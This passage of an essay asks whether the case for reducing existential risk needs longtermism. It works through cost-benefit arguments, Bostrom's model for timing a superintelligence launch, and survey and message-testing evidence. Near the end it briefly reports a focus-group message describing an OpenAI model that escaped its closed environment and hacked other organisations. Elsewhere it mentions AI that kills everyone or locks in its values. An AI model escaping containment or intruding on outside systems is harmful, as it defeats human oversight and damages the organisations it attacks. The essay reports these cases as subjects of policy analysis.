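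Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that self-interest may not be enough. A safer world would benefit almost everyone, but a person who campaigns for it bears much of the burden and receives only a tiny share of the benefit. Politicians also have little incentive to act, because most voters know little about the risks. Baum likewise thinks the far future can inspire people in a way that nearer benefits may not. He quotes the writer Jonathan Schell, who described the thought of "cutting off life's flow" as almost too shocking to contemplate.

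In the lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the Labor minister and economist Andrew Leigh cites Jones's figure of more than 8% of output to argue that extinction risk deserves serious attention even if we ignore future generations. But he also says it is hard to believe that additional worthwhile lives have no moral value, and appeals to people's wish to be good ancestors.

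## Where the justifications recommend different actions

A minister can ask voters to pay for pandemic defences for their own sake and for their descendants' sake, and she doesn't have to choose between these reasons as long as both support the same budget. Shulman and Thornley think the two reasons do support similar policies. In their view, a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that follows a "strong longtermist policy" because it regards the absence of future generations as an enormous moral loss. If they are right, longtermists lose very little by no longer appealing to future generations in politics.

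### Why the first safeguards matter most

Shulman and Thornley argue in part that the two policies overlap. Work on AI safety, monitoring for new pathogens and safer laboratories are among the best ways to reduce existential risk, and Shulman and Thornley calculate that these measures also save living people cheaply enough for a government to fund them. A longtermist government would also fund projects too expensive to pass that test, but Shulman and Thornley expect those projects to add little, partly because each safeguard makes the others less useful.

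They illustrate this with invented figures. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak ends in existential catastrophe. The total existential risk is then 1%. Paying the world's biomedical researchers to do safer work would halve the chance of an outbreak, and a network that monitors wastewater would halve the chance that an outbreak ends in catastrophe. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. But if the network already exists, the risk is 0.5%, and safer research would reduce it by only 0.25 points.

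If every further safeguard also halved the remaining risk, a government would remove half of the original risk by buying one and 87.5% by buying three. All later safeguards together could remove only the last 12.5%. So the claim depends on how many effective safeguards pass the cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley judge that the most promising ones do, but their main calculation covers the whole programme, not each project.

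Some safeguards also make others *more* useful. A monitoring network that finds a new virus in a city's wastewater saves few people if the hospitals have no protective equipment and nobody can make a vaccine. In such cases the second safeguard may achieve more than the first.

Another difficulty with "almost as much" is that it describes probabilities. Suppose the cost-benefit government stops when 0.25 percentage points of risk are left. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, removing the rest would save 20 million lives in expectation. If 10<sup>16</sup> future people count equally, it would save 25 trillion. A longtermist can agree that three quarters of the risk has gone and still think the last quarter worth far more money than the government will spend. Shulman and Thornley think no democracy would keep paying for the larger programme, so the most she can realistically hope for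 is the cost-benefit policy, which would be a great improvement on what governments do now.

### Nuclear war, refuges and five dollars a head

Apart from the size of the budget, Shulman and Thornley admit two differences in how the governments would spend it, one of which concerns nuclear weapons. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%, because he expects humanity to recover from most such wars. A treaty that cut these risks by a tenth would therefore lower the chance of a war that kills billions by 0.5 percentage points, but directly lower existential risk by only 0.01 points. Cutting Ord's 3% risk from engineered pandemics by a tenth would lower existential risk by 0.3 points. If the two measures cost the same, a government protecting its citizens might well prefer the treaty, while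 a longtermist would consider the pandemic measure thirty times as valuable.

This probably exaggerates the disagreement. A nuclear war could leave humanity more vulnerable to other catastrophes and damage the character of the societies that shape what comes after it. Shulman and Thornley also point out that a cost-benefit government would already have funded the best work on AI and pandemics, so moving more money there would achieve less. International agreements would bring the policies closer still. For example, replacing fossil fuels may cost any one country more than it gains, but countries acting together could all benefit. They would also reduce the chance that a hotter climate drives them into conflict or into risky technological remedies.

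The other difference concerns refuges, which are large, well-stocked shelters where a few people could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. Suppose a refuge already houses 5,000 Americans when a catastrophe strikes and saves them all. At the 1.85% chance of catastrophe per decade that Shulman and Thornley derive from Ord's figures, the refuge saves just over 90 lives in expectation, worth about $650 million at $7 million per life. If the refuge costs more than that over the decade, it fails the cost-benefit test even on these generous assumptions. But if it lowers the probability of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, it saves 100 billion future lives in expectation, counting 10<sup>16</sup> future people equally.

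Shulman and Thornley would base funding for refuges on what they call "altruistic willingness to pay", the amount citizens would give to uphold their moral commitments. They follow the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argue that regulators should count such sums because people are worse off when something they care about morally is lost. American officials have already done this in other areas. When the Department of Justice assessed a rule on access to public buildings, it noted the benefits would exceed the costs even if people who don't use wheelchairs would pay only pennies each for the sake of those who do.

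Economists have a reason to be wary of counting altruism in cost-benefit analysis. If I care about my neighbour, I care about the taxes she pays as well as the benefits she receives. Counting only my concern for her benefits would make us both pay too much, but if we also count my concern for her taxes, the two cancel out. Shulman and Thornley accept this but reply that it doesn't apply to refuges, because future generations won't pay for the ones we build.

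If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year each (an illustrative figure, not a survey result), the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough to build extensive ones. Their remedy gives longtermism a role again, but only through the values citizens hold. Longtermists may try to persuade other citizens that refuges are worth paying for, but if they fail, the government should build few or none.

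### What a donor would buy

A donor can spend money in any country and on any problem, so a project that passes a government's cost-benefit test may still be a poor use of her money. Before discounting, the United States could justify spending up to $23 trillion to reduce extinction risk by one percentage point (1% of 330 million people, at $7 million each). The same reduction would save 80 million people worldwide. If bednets could keep saving lives for $4,000 each on that scale, they would save as many people for $320 billion. A project that reduces the risk by one point for $1 trillion is therefore well worth the money for the American government, but a donor who counts only people alive today would do better to buy bednets.

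The donor's limit depends on the cost of saving a life by other means. GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities, regularly revises its estimates of this cost. With 7.8 billion people and a cost of $3,000 a life, the limit is $234 billion. With 8 billion people and $5,500 a life, it is $440 billion. The cost of reducing extinction risk is much more uncertain, and an estimate of it could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

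That cost will probably also rise as people take the cheapest opportunities. Suppose the first percentage point costs $10 billion, the second $100 billion and the third $1 trillion. Counting only people now alive, that is $125, $1,250 and $12,500 per life. The donor should pay for the first two points and then switch to bednets. A total utilitarian who expects 10<sup>16</sup> future people would buy the third as well, since it costs her about one cent per life. The two donors disagree only once the field is well funded, so a new donor needs to know how much others have already committed.

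Several common shortcuts make the case from living people look stronger than it is. One is to multiply the risk over the whole century by the present population, even though most people now alive will have died of other causes by its end. Suppose the risk is spread evenly over 100 years and the number of today's people still alive falls steadily to zero over the first 80. On average, 3.2 billion of them would be alive when a catastrophe struck. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would then save an expected 32 million of them instead of 80 million, and at $4,000 a life, the donor's spending limit would fall from $320 billion to $128 billion. Those still alive would also be older, with fewer years to lose.

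Another mistake is to confuse a percentage of a risk with a percentage point. Suppose $250 billion spent on biological defences would remove 1% of Ord's 3% pandemic risk. The risk would fall by 0.03 percentage points, which would save 2.4 million living people at about $104,000 each, or 26 times the cost of saving them with bednets. Reading the 1% as a whole percentage point would overstate the benefit by a factor of 33.

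In these calculations, effective altruists commonly use a range of $100 million to $1 billion for cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points, which would save living people for between $125 and $1,250 each. But the lower figure was proposed as the amount donors *should* be willing to pay for such a cut, probably with future people in mind. It is not an estimate of what projects achieve, so it doesn't prove that any project could deliver the cut for that amount.

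A donor who cares only about living people might therefore reasonably fund either the best work on catastrophes or bednets. But she doesn't need to become a strong longtermist to choose the work on catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley's programme costs twenty times as much as bednets for each life it saves worldwide, so she would prefer the programme if she thought a global catastrophe was more than twenty times as bad as the deaths it caused. Many people who have never thought about trillions of future lives might agree. Others wouldn't, and a campaigner who tells them that longtermism makes no difference may be misleading them.

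### Catastrophes that leave people alive

The donor's calculation counts deaths, but existential catastrophes don't always kill people. *X-risk Mitigation Does Actually Require Longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that the deaths of eight billion people are reason enough to prevent extinction, but argues that concern about every other existential risk depends on longtermist ideas. Its examples include bad values that become permanent, an irreversible loss of technology, and events that stop humanity from reaching technological maturity. We call these catastrophes because they curtail humanity's long-term potential, which doesn't matter to someone interested only in the next few decades.

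Readers of the post reply that most of these events would also be terrible for people alive now. An irreversible collapse of technology would ruin the lives of people who lived through it, and an artificial intelligence able to impose its values forever might also kill everybody. One reader adds that most longtermist projects require us to care only about our grandchildren or great-grandchildren, and that the rest perhaps require us to care about the next thousand years.

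These replies are right about many actions, even if the post is right about the concept. Suppose life under a world dictatorship would be half as good as life is now. The 8 billion people alive when it began, with an average of 40 years left, would together lose the equivalent of 160 billion years of life, half of what they would lose in an extinction. That loss would be reason enough for them to resist the dictatorship, without a theory about the distant future.

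People who count only those now alive might not care whether a repressive regime was permanent. Suppose dissidents could ensure that the regime would fall after a century, but only by provoking much harsher repression in the meantime. People who count only those now alive would tell the dissidents not to try. A longtermist would think the freedom of everyone born afterwards was easily worth a hundred terrible years. The two would also disagree about how much it would matter if scientific progress halted in 2150, since that would do almost no harm to anybody now living.

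Another reader of *X-risk Mitigation Does Actually Require Longtermism* describes the difference as one of priorities. A permanent loss of technology is one of many problems that deserve attention for the sake of the living, but it ranks much higher for anyone who gives substantial weight to the long term. That seems the best description for disasters that would begin soon. Concern for the living gives no reason to prevent disasters that would begin after everyone now alive has died, so the case for preventing those requires at least some concern for later generations.

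### Superintelligence for the people alive today

Concern for the living can lower the priority of a long-term danger, and it can also favour taking a greater risk of extinction. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when it would be best to launch a superintelligent AI if we consider only people who already exist. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will die anyway.

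The simplest version of his model compares launching immediately with never launching. Without superintelligence, people have on average 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would lead to medicine that abolished ageing, so that everyone had the same low risk of dying each year as a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate they would live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it raises their life expectancy as long as

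(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, they should still accept a risk of up to 33%.

Despite these figures, waiting may be better than launching immediately, because it would give researchers time to make the system safer. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. In Bostrom's model, the best wait is then about eight months. Each year of delay gives the average person roughly a one in 40 chance of dying before the launch. After eight months the risk is down to about 18.6%, and another year of research would reduce it too little to make up for the deaths during that year. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years, which brings the risk down to the same 18.6%.

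In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom advised total utilitarians to always choose safety when it conflicts with speed. But he recognized that people with a person-affecting view would have a reason to hurry, because those now alive would have to survive long enough to benefit from humanity reaching the stars. They would need to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

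We can apply the 2003 reasoning to the case where the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. If the usable future lasts a billion years, a year's delay loses only a billionth of it. A total utilitarian should keep waiting until another year's research would lower the risk by less than that. She might stop sooner if something else could wipe out humanity in the meantime.

| Whose lives count | Best time to launch | Risk at launch |
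|---|---|---|
| People now alive | After 8 months | 18.6% |
| Everyone who might live, if other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year | After 29 years | 0.9% |
| Everyone who might live, if there are no other dangers | After about 160 years | About one in 100 million |

The first row follows Bostrom's model. The others assume that research keeps reducing the risk at the same rate for as long as necessary, which is unlikely, but more realistic assumptions probably wouldn't close so wide a gap. When the risk is 18.6%, people alive today would want to launch, even though waiting another year would reduce the risk by almost two percentage points. By the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste*, a two-point reduction would justify a delay of 20 million years.

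Bostrom tests several changes to the model. If people discount later years of their own lives by 3% a year, the best wait grows from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as it is now, they should launch at once. If they care less about extra years the longer they have lived, they should wait 1.1 years. Giving priority to the worst off tends to shorten the wait, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and may not live to see a safer launch.

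Even so, people alive today often have reason to favor a pause. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after a superintelligent system becomes available to study but before anyone deploys it widely. Many versions of his model therefore recommend reaching that point quickly and then pausing for a few months or years. He warns that a badly designed pause could move the work to the military or to less careful countries, or require controls that made the world more totalitarian. He also says his analysis doesn't by itself imply any particular policy, and he leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work.

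The 97% figure is a good reason to distrust the simplest version of the model. Imagine a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the remaining 3% another 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy rises from 40 years to 42, so the plan passes Bostrom's test, but hardly anyone would think it permissible. A defender could reply that in Bostrom's case everybody faces the same risk and has the same chance to benefit. That is a real difference, but it is one of fairness or consent, which the model leaves out.

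The model also leaves out much of what living people want. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic mentions that they want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to be able to understand the world they live in. Scheffler's account of why we want successors suggests that such wishes are deeply held. A defender of the paper replies that the person-affecting view may be only one part of a more plausible morality, and that it is worth finding out what each part implies before combining them. This is a sensible way to use the paper, but it means nobody should treat the eight months as advice.

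People who think only of their own survival can still oppose an early AI launch. *Full speed ahead* is a reply to Bostrom by a 58-year-old who worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. On Bostrom's assumptions, he should be more eager for an early launch than a younger person, but he finds the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, by contrast, supports Bostrom's conclusion that self-interest can encourage gambling. In that model, it can be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. Sharing safety techniques therefore won't always reduce existential risk. If a company refuses to launch a system with a 30% chance of disaster, a technique that lowers the chance to 10% may persuade it to go ahead.

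Shulman and Thornley's programme mostly avoids the conflict between speed and safety because its AI budget funds safety and governance research, which need not slow AI development. The conflict is much harder to avoid in a proposal to stop building AI.

### When survival is not the priority

Longtermists can also have reason to accept a greater risk of extinction. Under Bostrom's "Maxipok" rule, people acting for the general good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk*, the Forethought article discussed earlier, accepts longtermism but rejects this rule.

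Its main example is a world in which small terrorist groups can build weapons able to kill everyone. Forming a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. But the government would also be more authoritarian and less tolerant of cultural and moral diversity, and these faults would make the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasted. We can divide the effect of such a choice into two parts:

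change in value = (*P*<sub>new</sub> − *P*<sub>old</sub>) × *K*<sub>old</sub> + *P*<sub>new</sub> × (*K*<sub>new</sub> − *K*<sub>old</sub>).

Here *P* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* is the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. Let *K*<sub>old</sub> be 100. The world government adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 to expected value by increasing safety and subtracts 1 × 5 = 5 by making the future worse, so the longtermist should reject it, although she should accept it under maxipok.

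In this version of the story, people alive today might reject the world government as well, since losing 5% of the value of one's remaining life for certain is worse than a 1% chance of losing all of it. But suppose the new government would be harmless for a century and then become oppressive. People who cared only about the living would vote for it, because it would make them safer and do them no harm. The longtermist would still vote against it, leaving her contemporaries exposed to a 1% risk of death for the sake of people who might live in a million years.

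Maxipok would be a good rule if nearly all possible futures were either almost worthless or almost as good as possible, because little would matter except which of the two kinds we got. One reason to believe this is that any reasonably good civilisation might gradually discover what is best and do it. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that an immortal dictator could learn what was good and not care, or avoid hearing arguments that might change his mind. Different groups might also divide space among themselves, with some using their shares well and others badly, which would leave the future somewhere between worthless and ideal.

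Changes of this kind matter to a longtermist only if they last. According to the article, advanced AI could make them last, because digital agents can copy themselves exactly and could enforce a constitution indefinitely. It rates some permanent "lock-in" of values or institutions this century as at least as likely as extinction. Its proposals include international agreements to slow advanced AI, treaties that expire unless governments renew them, a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and measures to stop any single country or company from controlling the most powerful systems. A donor who moved money from vaccines to space law for these reasons would be acting consistently with longtermism but doing less to protect people alive today.

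*Beyond Existential Risk* points out that an even odder priority would follow from the reply that dictatorships and constitutions always fade in the end and only extinction lasts for ever. If an AI killed every human being and then built its own civilisation, a civilisation of human origin would have survived. A longtermist who wanted only to keep such a civilisation going would not have to work on preventing the killing.

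### Actions and reasons

The table applies four justifications to six kinds of action, assuming roughly current government and donor spending. Many entries are inferences from the arguments above, and a different estimate of cost or risk could change several of them. "Survival first" describes a longtermist who follows Maxipok, and "better futures" describes one who also wants to improve the futures in which humanity survives.

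| Action | Cost-benefit analysis by a large country | Donor who counts only living people | Longtermist: survival first | Longtermist: better futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic detection | Yes | Perhaps, if it saves lives as cheaply as bednets | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear arms control | Yes, often a high priority | Perhaps, if it is cheap | Yes, usually after AI and pandemics | Yes, partly because war could worsen later societies |
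| AI safety research | Yes | Yes, while cheap opportunities remain | Yes, a high priority | Yes, along with work on who controls AI |
| Refuges | Only if citizens will pay for the sake of future people | No | Yes | Yes, if the survivors would probably build a good society |
| Slower technology | Only if the added safety outweighs the lost benefits | Often only briefly, if AI could greatly lengthen lives | Yes, if delay lowers the total risk | Yes, if delay leads to better decisions |
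| Preventing dystopia | Yes, for the harm it would do to living citizens | Yes, if it might begin soon | Yes, if it would be permanent and drastic | Yes, including milder harms that would be permanent |

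## Whether longtermism puts people off: the evidence

When longtermism and concern for the living support the same action, campaigners can use whichever reason persuades more people. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, argues that they should usually leave longtermism out. Effective altruists were describing more and more of their projects as longtermist, and he thought the label rarely helped and might do harm.

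His main example is artificial intelligence. A forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a 10% chance of AI that would transform the world by 2031, and a 50% chance by 2052. Alexander concluded that anyone under about 50 might be killed by AI, along with everyone they know. Yet effective altruists often opened the subject by asking whether people in the year 30,000 matter as much as we do. Alexander thinks this question is an inefficient way to warn someone about a danger to her own life, though he doesn't claim that future people matter less. The same applies to pandemics and nuclear war, since most projects in those areas aim to prevent disasters in the next 10 to 30 years.

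Alexander also thinks that talking directly about existential risk protects campaigners from the charge that they neglect people who are suffering now. Objections would then focus on the question he considers most important, whether there is a high chance that we will all die soon. He would still want longtermist philosophers to be open about their view. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, had recently made much the same proposal in "Simplify EA Pitches to 'Holy Shit, X-Risk'". On this approach, someone who sees even a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone in her lifetime has enough reason to work on the problem.

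Potential recruits who would gladly work on vaccines or AI safety may leave after an introduction that strikes them as too utilitarian or abstract. Some effective altruists have therefore proposed a separate movement against extinction, which people could join without changing their moral views.

Longtermism could put off the public and still attract recruits. A referendum campaign needs the approval of most voters, while a recruiter may need only a few strongly committed people. Suppose a longtermist talk bores 700 out of 1,000 students but persuades ten to change careers, while a talk about surviving the next pandemic pleases 700 but persuades only five. The longtermist talk would be better for hiring researchers, even though the pandemic talk would be better for winning a vote. Policymakers are a third audience, and they need reasons they can defend to colleagues and voters. Most of the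 available evidence concerns the public.

### MacAskill's message tests

MacAskill replied to Alexander that it is easy to guess wrongly which ideas will appeal to people, and that small changes of wording can matter a lot. For example, he expected very different reactions to "We care about future generations" and "We care about the unborn". He also cited earlier tests by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, in which the educated public reacted about equally well to longtermism and existential risk.

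In the same tests, people rated how much the government should prepare for about ten dangers, and AI came last. This mattered to MacAskill because he thought AI accounted for most existential risk. In practice, Alexander's pitch would mostly be about AI, which many people dismissed as a worry for technology enthusiasts or doomsday cults.

The three most successful messages were roughly these:

- COVID-19 showed that unforeseen events can be devastating, so we must prepare for pandemics and other risks to humanity's long-term future.
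- Any single threat may be unlikely in a given year, but the odds that your children or grandchildren will face one are uncomfortably high.
- We should ensure a good future for our children's children, and for their children too.

A reader objected that the first two messages emphasise risk much more than longtermism, and suspected that even the third owed some of its appeal to the phrase about ensuring a good future. The reader also couldn't find the results on Rethink Priorities' website. The objection about emphasis seems right, because grandchildren are much closer to us than people in the year 30,000, and none of the messages implies that it is good to create more people. The tests are some evidence that weak longtermism can be popular, but little evidence about the strong version.

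MacAskill prefers to promote the weak version of longtermism anyway. He recommended trying both "longtermism" and "existential risk" to see which caught on, but leaned towards "longtermism" because he worried about campaigns that promote a means instead of the underlying goal.

### How people rate longtermism

Rethink Priorities published three further studies in November 2024. One randomly assigned about 2,100 American adults to rate a list of names, descriptions without the names, or both together. Participants used a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal".

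The description of longtermism closely followed MacAskill's definition, adding that this future might be hundreds or thousands of years away. The researchers described "global catastrophic risk reduction" as a field that tries to reduce threats to civilisation such as pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid impacts. Longtermism did badly in all three groups. When asked to choose their favourite and least favourite items, people chose longtermism most often as their least favourite and least often as their favourite. Global catastrophic risk reduction did at least moderately well in every group.

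In another study, about 1,200 British adults rated each name together with its description. AI safety averaged 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. Rethink Priorities estimated that about 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism and about 70% would choose effective giving over longtermism if they had to pick one. Longtermism also came last when people said which subject they would most like to learn about.

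Longtermism's score of 4.75 is above the midpoint of 4, so on average people liked it slightly, though less than the alternatives. Each person rated several items, which may have encouraged them to compare the items and widened the gaps. Rethink Priorities described the studies as pilots, large enough to detect only fairly big differences.

Some of the results support MacAskill's warning about guesswork. Rethink Priorities let people bet on six of the comparisons before seeing the results, and the markets favoured the wrong answer in four. For instance, traders expected the British public to like effective altruism more than global catastrophic risk reduction, and effective giving more than AI safety. But they correctly predicted that Americans would prefer the term "existential risk reduction" to "longtermism".

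### Whether people dislike the word or the idea

People might rate longtermism poorly because the word is unfamiliar or sounds like an ideology, because the description is abstract, or because they disagree with the moral idea. The word can't be the whole explanation, since longtermism also did badly in the American study among people who saw only the description. Effective altruism is an "-ism" too, and it did much better than longtermism in Britain.

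The moral idea is harder to separate from the way the researchers described it. They presented longtermism as a view about moral priorities, and global catastrophic risk reduction as practical work against a list of familiar dangers. A fairer comparison would describe the same programme against pandemics and nuclear war twice, once as protecting people alive today and once as protecting people born in 500 years. The American study did use identical descriptions for "existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction", so any difference between those two must come from their names.

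Rethink Priorities reported more direct evidence about the moral idea in a comment on *older people may place less moral value on the far future*. In two samples, 47% to 61% of people thought helping people now mattered more than treating future people as equals, while 18% to 34% thought the reverse. Older people favoured the present more strongly. So part of the resistance is probably moral, and a better name wouldn't remove it. But someone can put present people first and still care about later generations, which is all weak longtermism requires.

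Mentioning the end of humanity doesn't always put people off. In the remaining Rethink Priorities study, about 1,400 Americans saw either a mild or a more controversial description of each of several causes. The controversial description of pandemic preparedness mentioned man-made diseases that could threaten "the destruction of humanity", and people liked it about as much as the mild version. Rethink Priorities suggests that COVID-19 may have made such warnings sound less alarmist than similar warnings about other threats.

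### Reminding people of the future

These surveys measured first impressions, but people may change their minds after considering what extinction would prevent. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested this with a version of Parfit's comparison between two wars. It asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. It then asked those who ranked them in that order whether the difference was bigger between the first two or the last two. People who chose the last two considered extinction "uniquely bad".

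The researchers changed the scenario for some groups. In one version the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. In a third, the researchers reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if it survived, even after losing 80% of its population. In a fourth, they told participants that the survivors' descendants would live for a very long time without war, crime or sadness.

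| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People whose top cause is existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The table gives the share of each group who considered extinction uniquely bad. Different people saw each version, so the differences between rows don't show anyone changing their answer. The percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes in some other order. If we include them, the British figures are about 19% with no prompt, 39% with the reminder and 67% with the happy future.

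This is good evidence that longtermist considerations can persuade people. In both countries, a short reminder roughly doubled the share who considered extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and neglect what would come later. The results for zebras and sterility support this explanation, since both versions involve less suffering for human victims. However, the effect of sterility in the American sample was too small to be statistically reliable.

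The reminder may also have hinted at the answer the researchers expected, since it asked people to "please remember" the long-term consequences. The happy-future version is less relevant to real campaigns, because nobody can honestly promise voters a world without crime or sadness. It also said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. People who judged extinction uniquely bad might therefore have agreed with Frick or Knutzen, who care about humanity's capacities and projects, rather than with total utilitarians.

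Schubert and colleagues asked a separate sample of 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, just above the midpoint. People who thought so were slightly more likely to consider extinction bad (correlation 0.22), but 78% of the sample considered it bad. Most people don't seem to need a firm belief in the value of creating happy people to think extinction is bad, which is useful to anyone who wants to campaign against extinction without defending total utilitarianism.

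### Concern about extinction and willingness to put it first

A campaigner needs people to support spending money to prevent extinction, and people might agree that extinction would be uniquely bad but still not support the spending. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) studied how people weigh extinction against other problems in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, using samples collected in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024.

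Some longtermist concerns were already common among the participants. They most strongly endorsed three reasons for thinking extinction would be bad: it would erase all human progress, we have a duty to protect future generations, and the people dying would suffer. In one American sample, the median answer to how much of its income the world should spend on reducing the risk of extinction was 11%, while the median guess at current spending was 2%.

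How Coleman and colleagues asked about priorities greatly affected the answers. In the same sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But when another American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Participants don't seem to have ranked it low because they thought it very unlikely, since the median estimate of its probability this century was 5% in the United States and 15% in China. The median participant said the probability would have to be 30% in the United States and 40% in China for extinction to be the top priority.

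Coleman and colleagues then tried to change these priorities. They first asked half of 1,000 Americans how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. When asked the same question about extinction, these participants gave a lower probability than the other group, with a median of 9.5% compared with 20%. Yet they gave extinction no higher priority than the other group did when comparing it with education, healthcare and other problems.

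A second experiment, with 568 Americans, tested a premise of the longtermist argument more directly. Half the participants took a 10-to-15-minute lesson on expected value. They learned, for example, that preparing for an unlikely volcanic eruption can be worthwhile if the eruption would kill thousands of people. Most could apply the concept correctly in practice problems, but the lesson didn't change how they ranked extinction against other issues. It did lower their median estimate of the chance of extinction, which was 5%, compared with 12% in the untrained group.

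The lesson taught a way of reasoning about risk, so its results don't show what would happen if people also became convinced that trillions of future lives were at stake. But they are a reason not to expect too much from the change in moral judgment that Schubert and colleagues produced, because people might accept that extinction is uniquely bad and still put hospitals first.

### When extinction itself puts people off

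Alexander's advice to talk about existential risk instead of longtermism may not go far enough. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction haven't mobilised the public against dangerous AI for long, because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth, and can't connect the warnings with their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that threats to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

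Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that the order of the arguments matters too. In July and August 2026, the company played messages about AI to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions on dials. The most persuasive case for safety rules began with current problems such as lost jobs, harm to children and threats to privacy. It then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its closed environment and hacked other organisations, before turning to possible catastrophes. Engagious found that this approach worked with both sexes and on both sides of politics, though focus groups can't show how many people in a country would agree.

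These findings are hard to reconcile with the British survey, in which AI safety came top. But the British respondents rated how much they liked an idea called "AI safety", which is easier to approve of than a warning that AI might kill them. People can also like a cause without wanting to campaign for it.

If campaigners should drop longtermism because it persuades fewer people, then by the same reasoning they may also need to say less about extinction. But a campaign about jobs might win retraining schemes and unemployment benefits, which would do nothing to stop an engineered virus or an AI that escaped human control. The message about AI with the widest appeal helps prevent catastrophe only if the people who respond to it also support measures against catastrophe.

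### Recruits and policymakers

The last column of Schubert and colleagues' results is the best evidence here about people already committed to the field. They recruited these participants through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups about existential risk, and kept only those who named existential risk as their most important cause. Without being prompted, 24 of the 28 who gave the usual ranking considered extinction uniquely bad. This suggests that the belief motivates many people devoted to the problem.

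Evidence from a movement's current members doesn't show how many other people stayed away. If a movement spends years recruiting people with arguments about the future, most of its members will find those arguments convincing. We would need to know about people who heard the arguments and left, or who never came because they had heard that the movement was about the distant future.

Recruiters disagree about whether longtermism puts people off. In the discussion of Alexander's post, one person who often talks to newcomers to effective altruism finds it much easier to make them take longtermism seriously than to convince them that AI might kill them personally. Dropping the moral controversy makes Alexander's case depend more on a factual one, which may be just as hard to win. Another participant answers that nobody will work on AI safety without accepting the factual claims, so starting with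 longtermism only adds another point to argue about.

That answer is persuasive to recruits who think the danger is large, but a recruit who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand may need the longtermist argument to justify working on it. Fear for one's own life usually isn't enough to justify a career either. If a researcher's work lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million, her own chance of dying falls by the same amount, and she could probably reduce it more by driving carefully. But with 8 billion people alive, her work saves 8,000 lives in expectation. To be motivated by this, she needs to care about strangers alive today, but not about people in the far future.

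None of these studies sampled policymakers, so they offer only indirect evidence about how policymakers would respond. Officials may react differently from voters. For example, a phrase that excites voters could make a cautious official suspicious.

### A better test

Asking people how much they like longtermism is not enough to settle the strategic question, because someone might dislike the philosophy and be no less willing to support a longtermist's plan for pandemic defences. Signatures on open letters don't settle it either. If thousands of people sign a warning about AI that mentions no moral theory, they may have signed because the danger worried them or because they trusted the other signatories. To learn whether leaving out the theory helped, we would have to know how many would have signed a version that included it.

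Researchers could test this more directly by describing the same plan for monitoring wastewater to several randomly chosen groups, telling one that it would protect their families, another that it would protect future generations, and a third that it would protect both. They could then compare how many people in each group donated, joined a mailing list or wrote to their representative. Rethink Priorities has proposed a similar test of effective altruism's appeal, using realistic advertisements and measuring interest in a mailing list. If the group that heard both reasons responded as often as the group that heard only about their families, campaigners would have little reason to hide their concern for the future.

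## Agreement without shared reasons: honesty and stability

If such a test showed that people gave more when they heard only about their own families, campaigners would have a good tactical reason to stop mentioning future generations. But some campaigners would then be giving the public reasons that were not their own, and supporters who joined for those reasons might leave when the campaigners wanted to go further. Political philosophers have long studied similar problems, because citizens who don't share a religion or a moral theory still have to live under the same laws.

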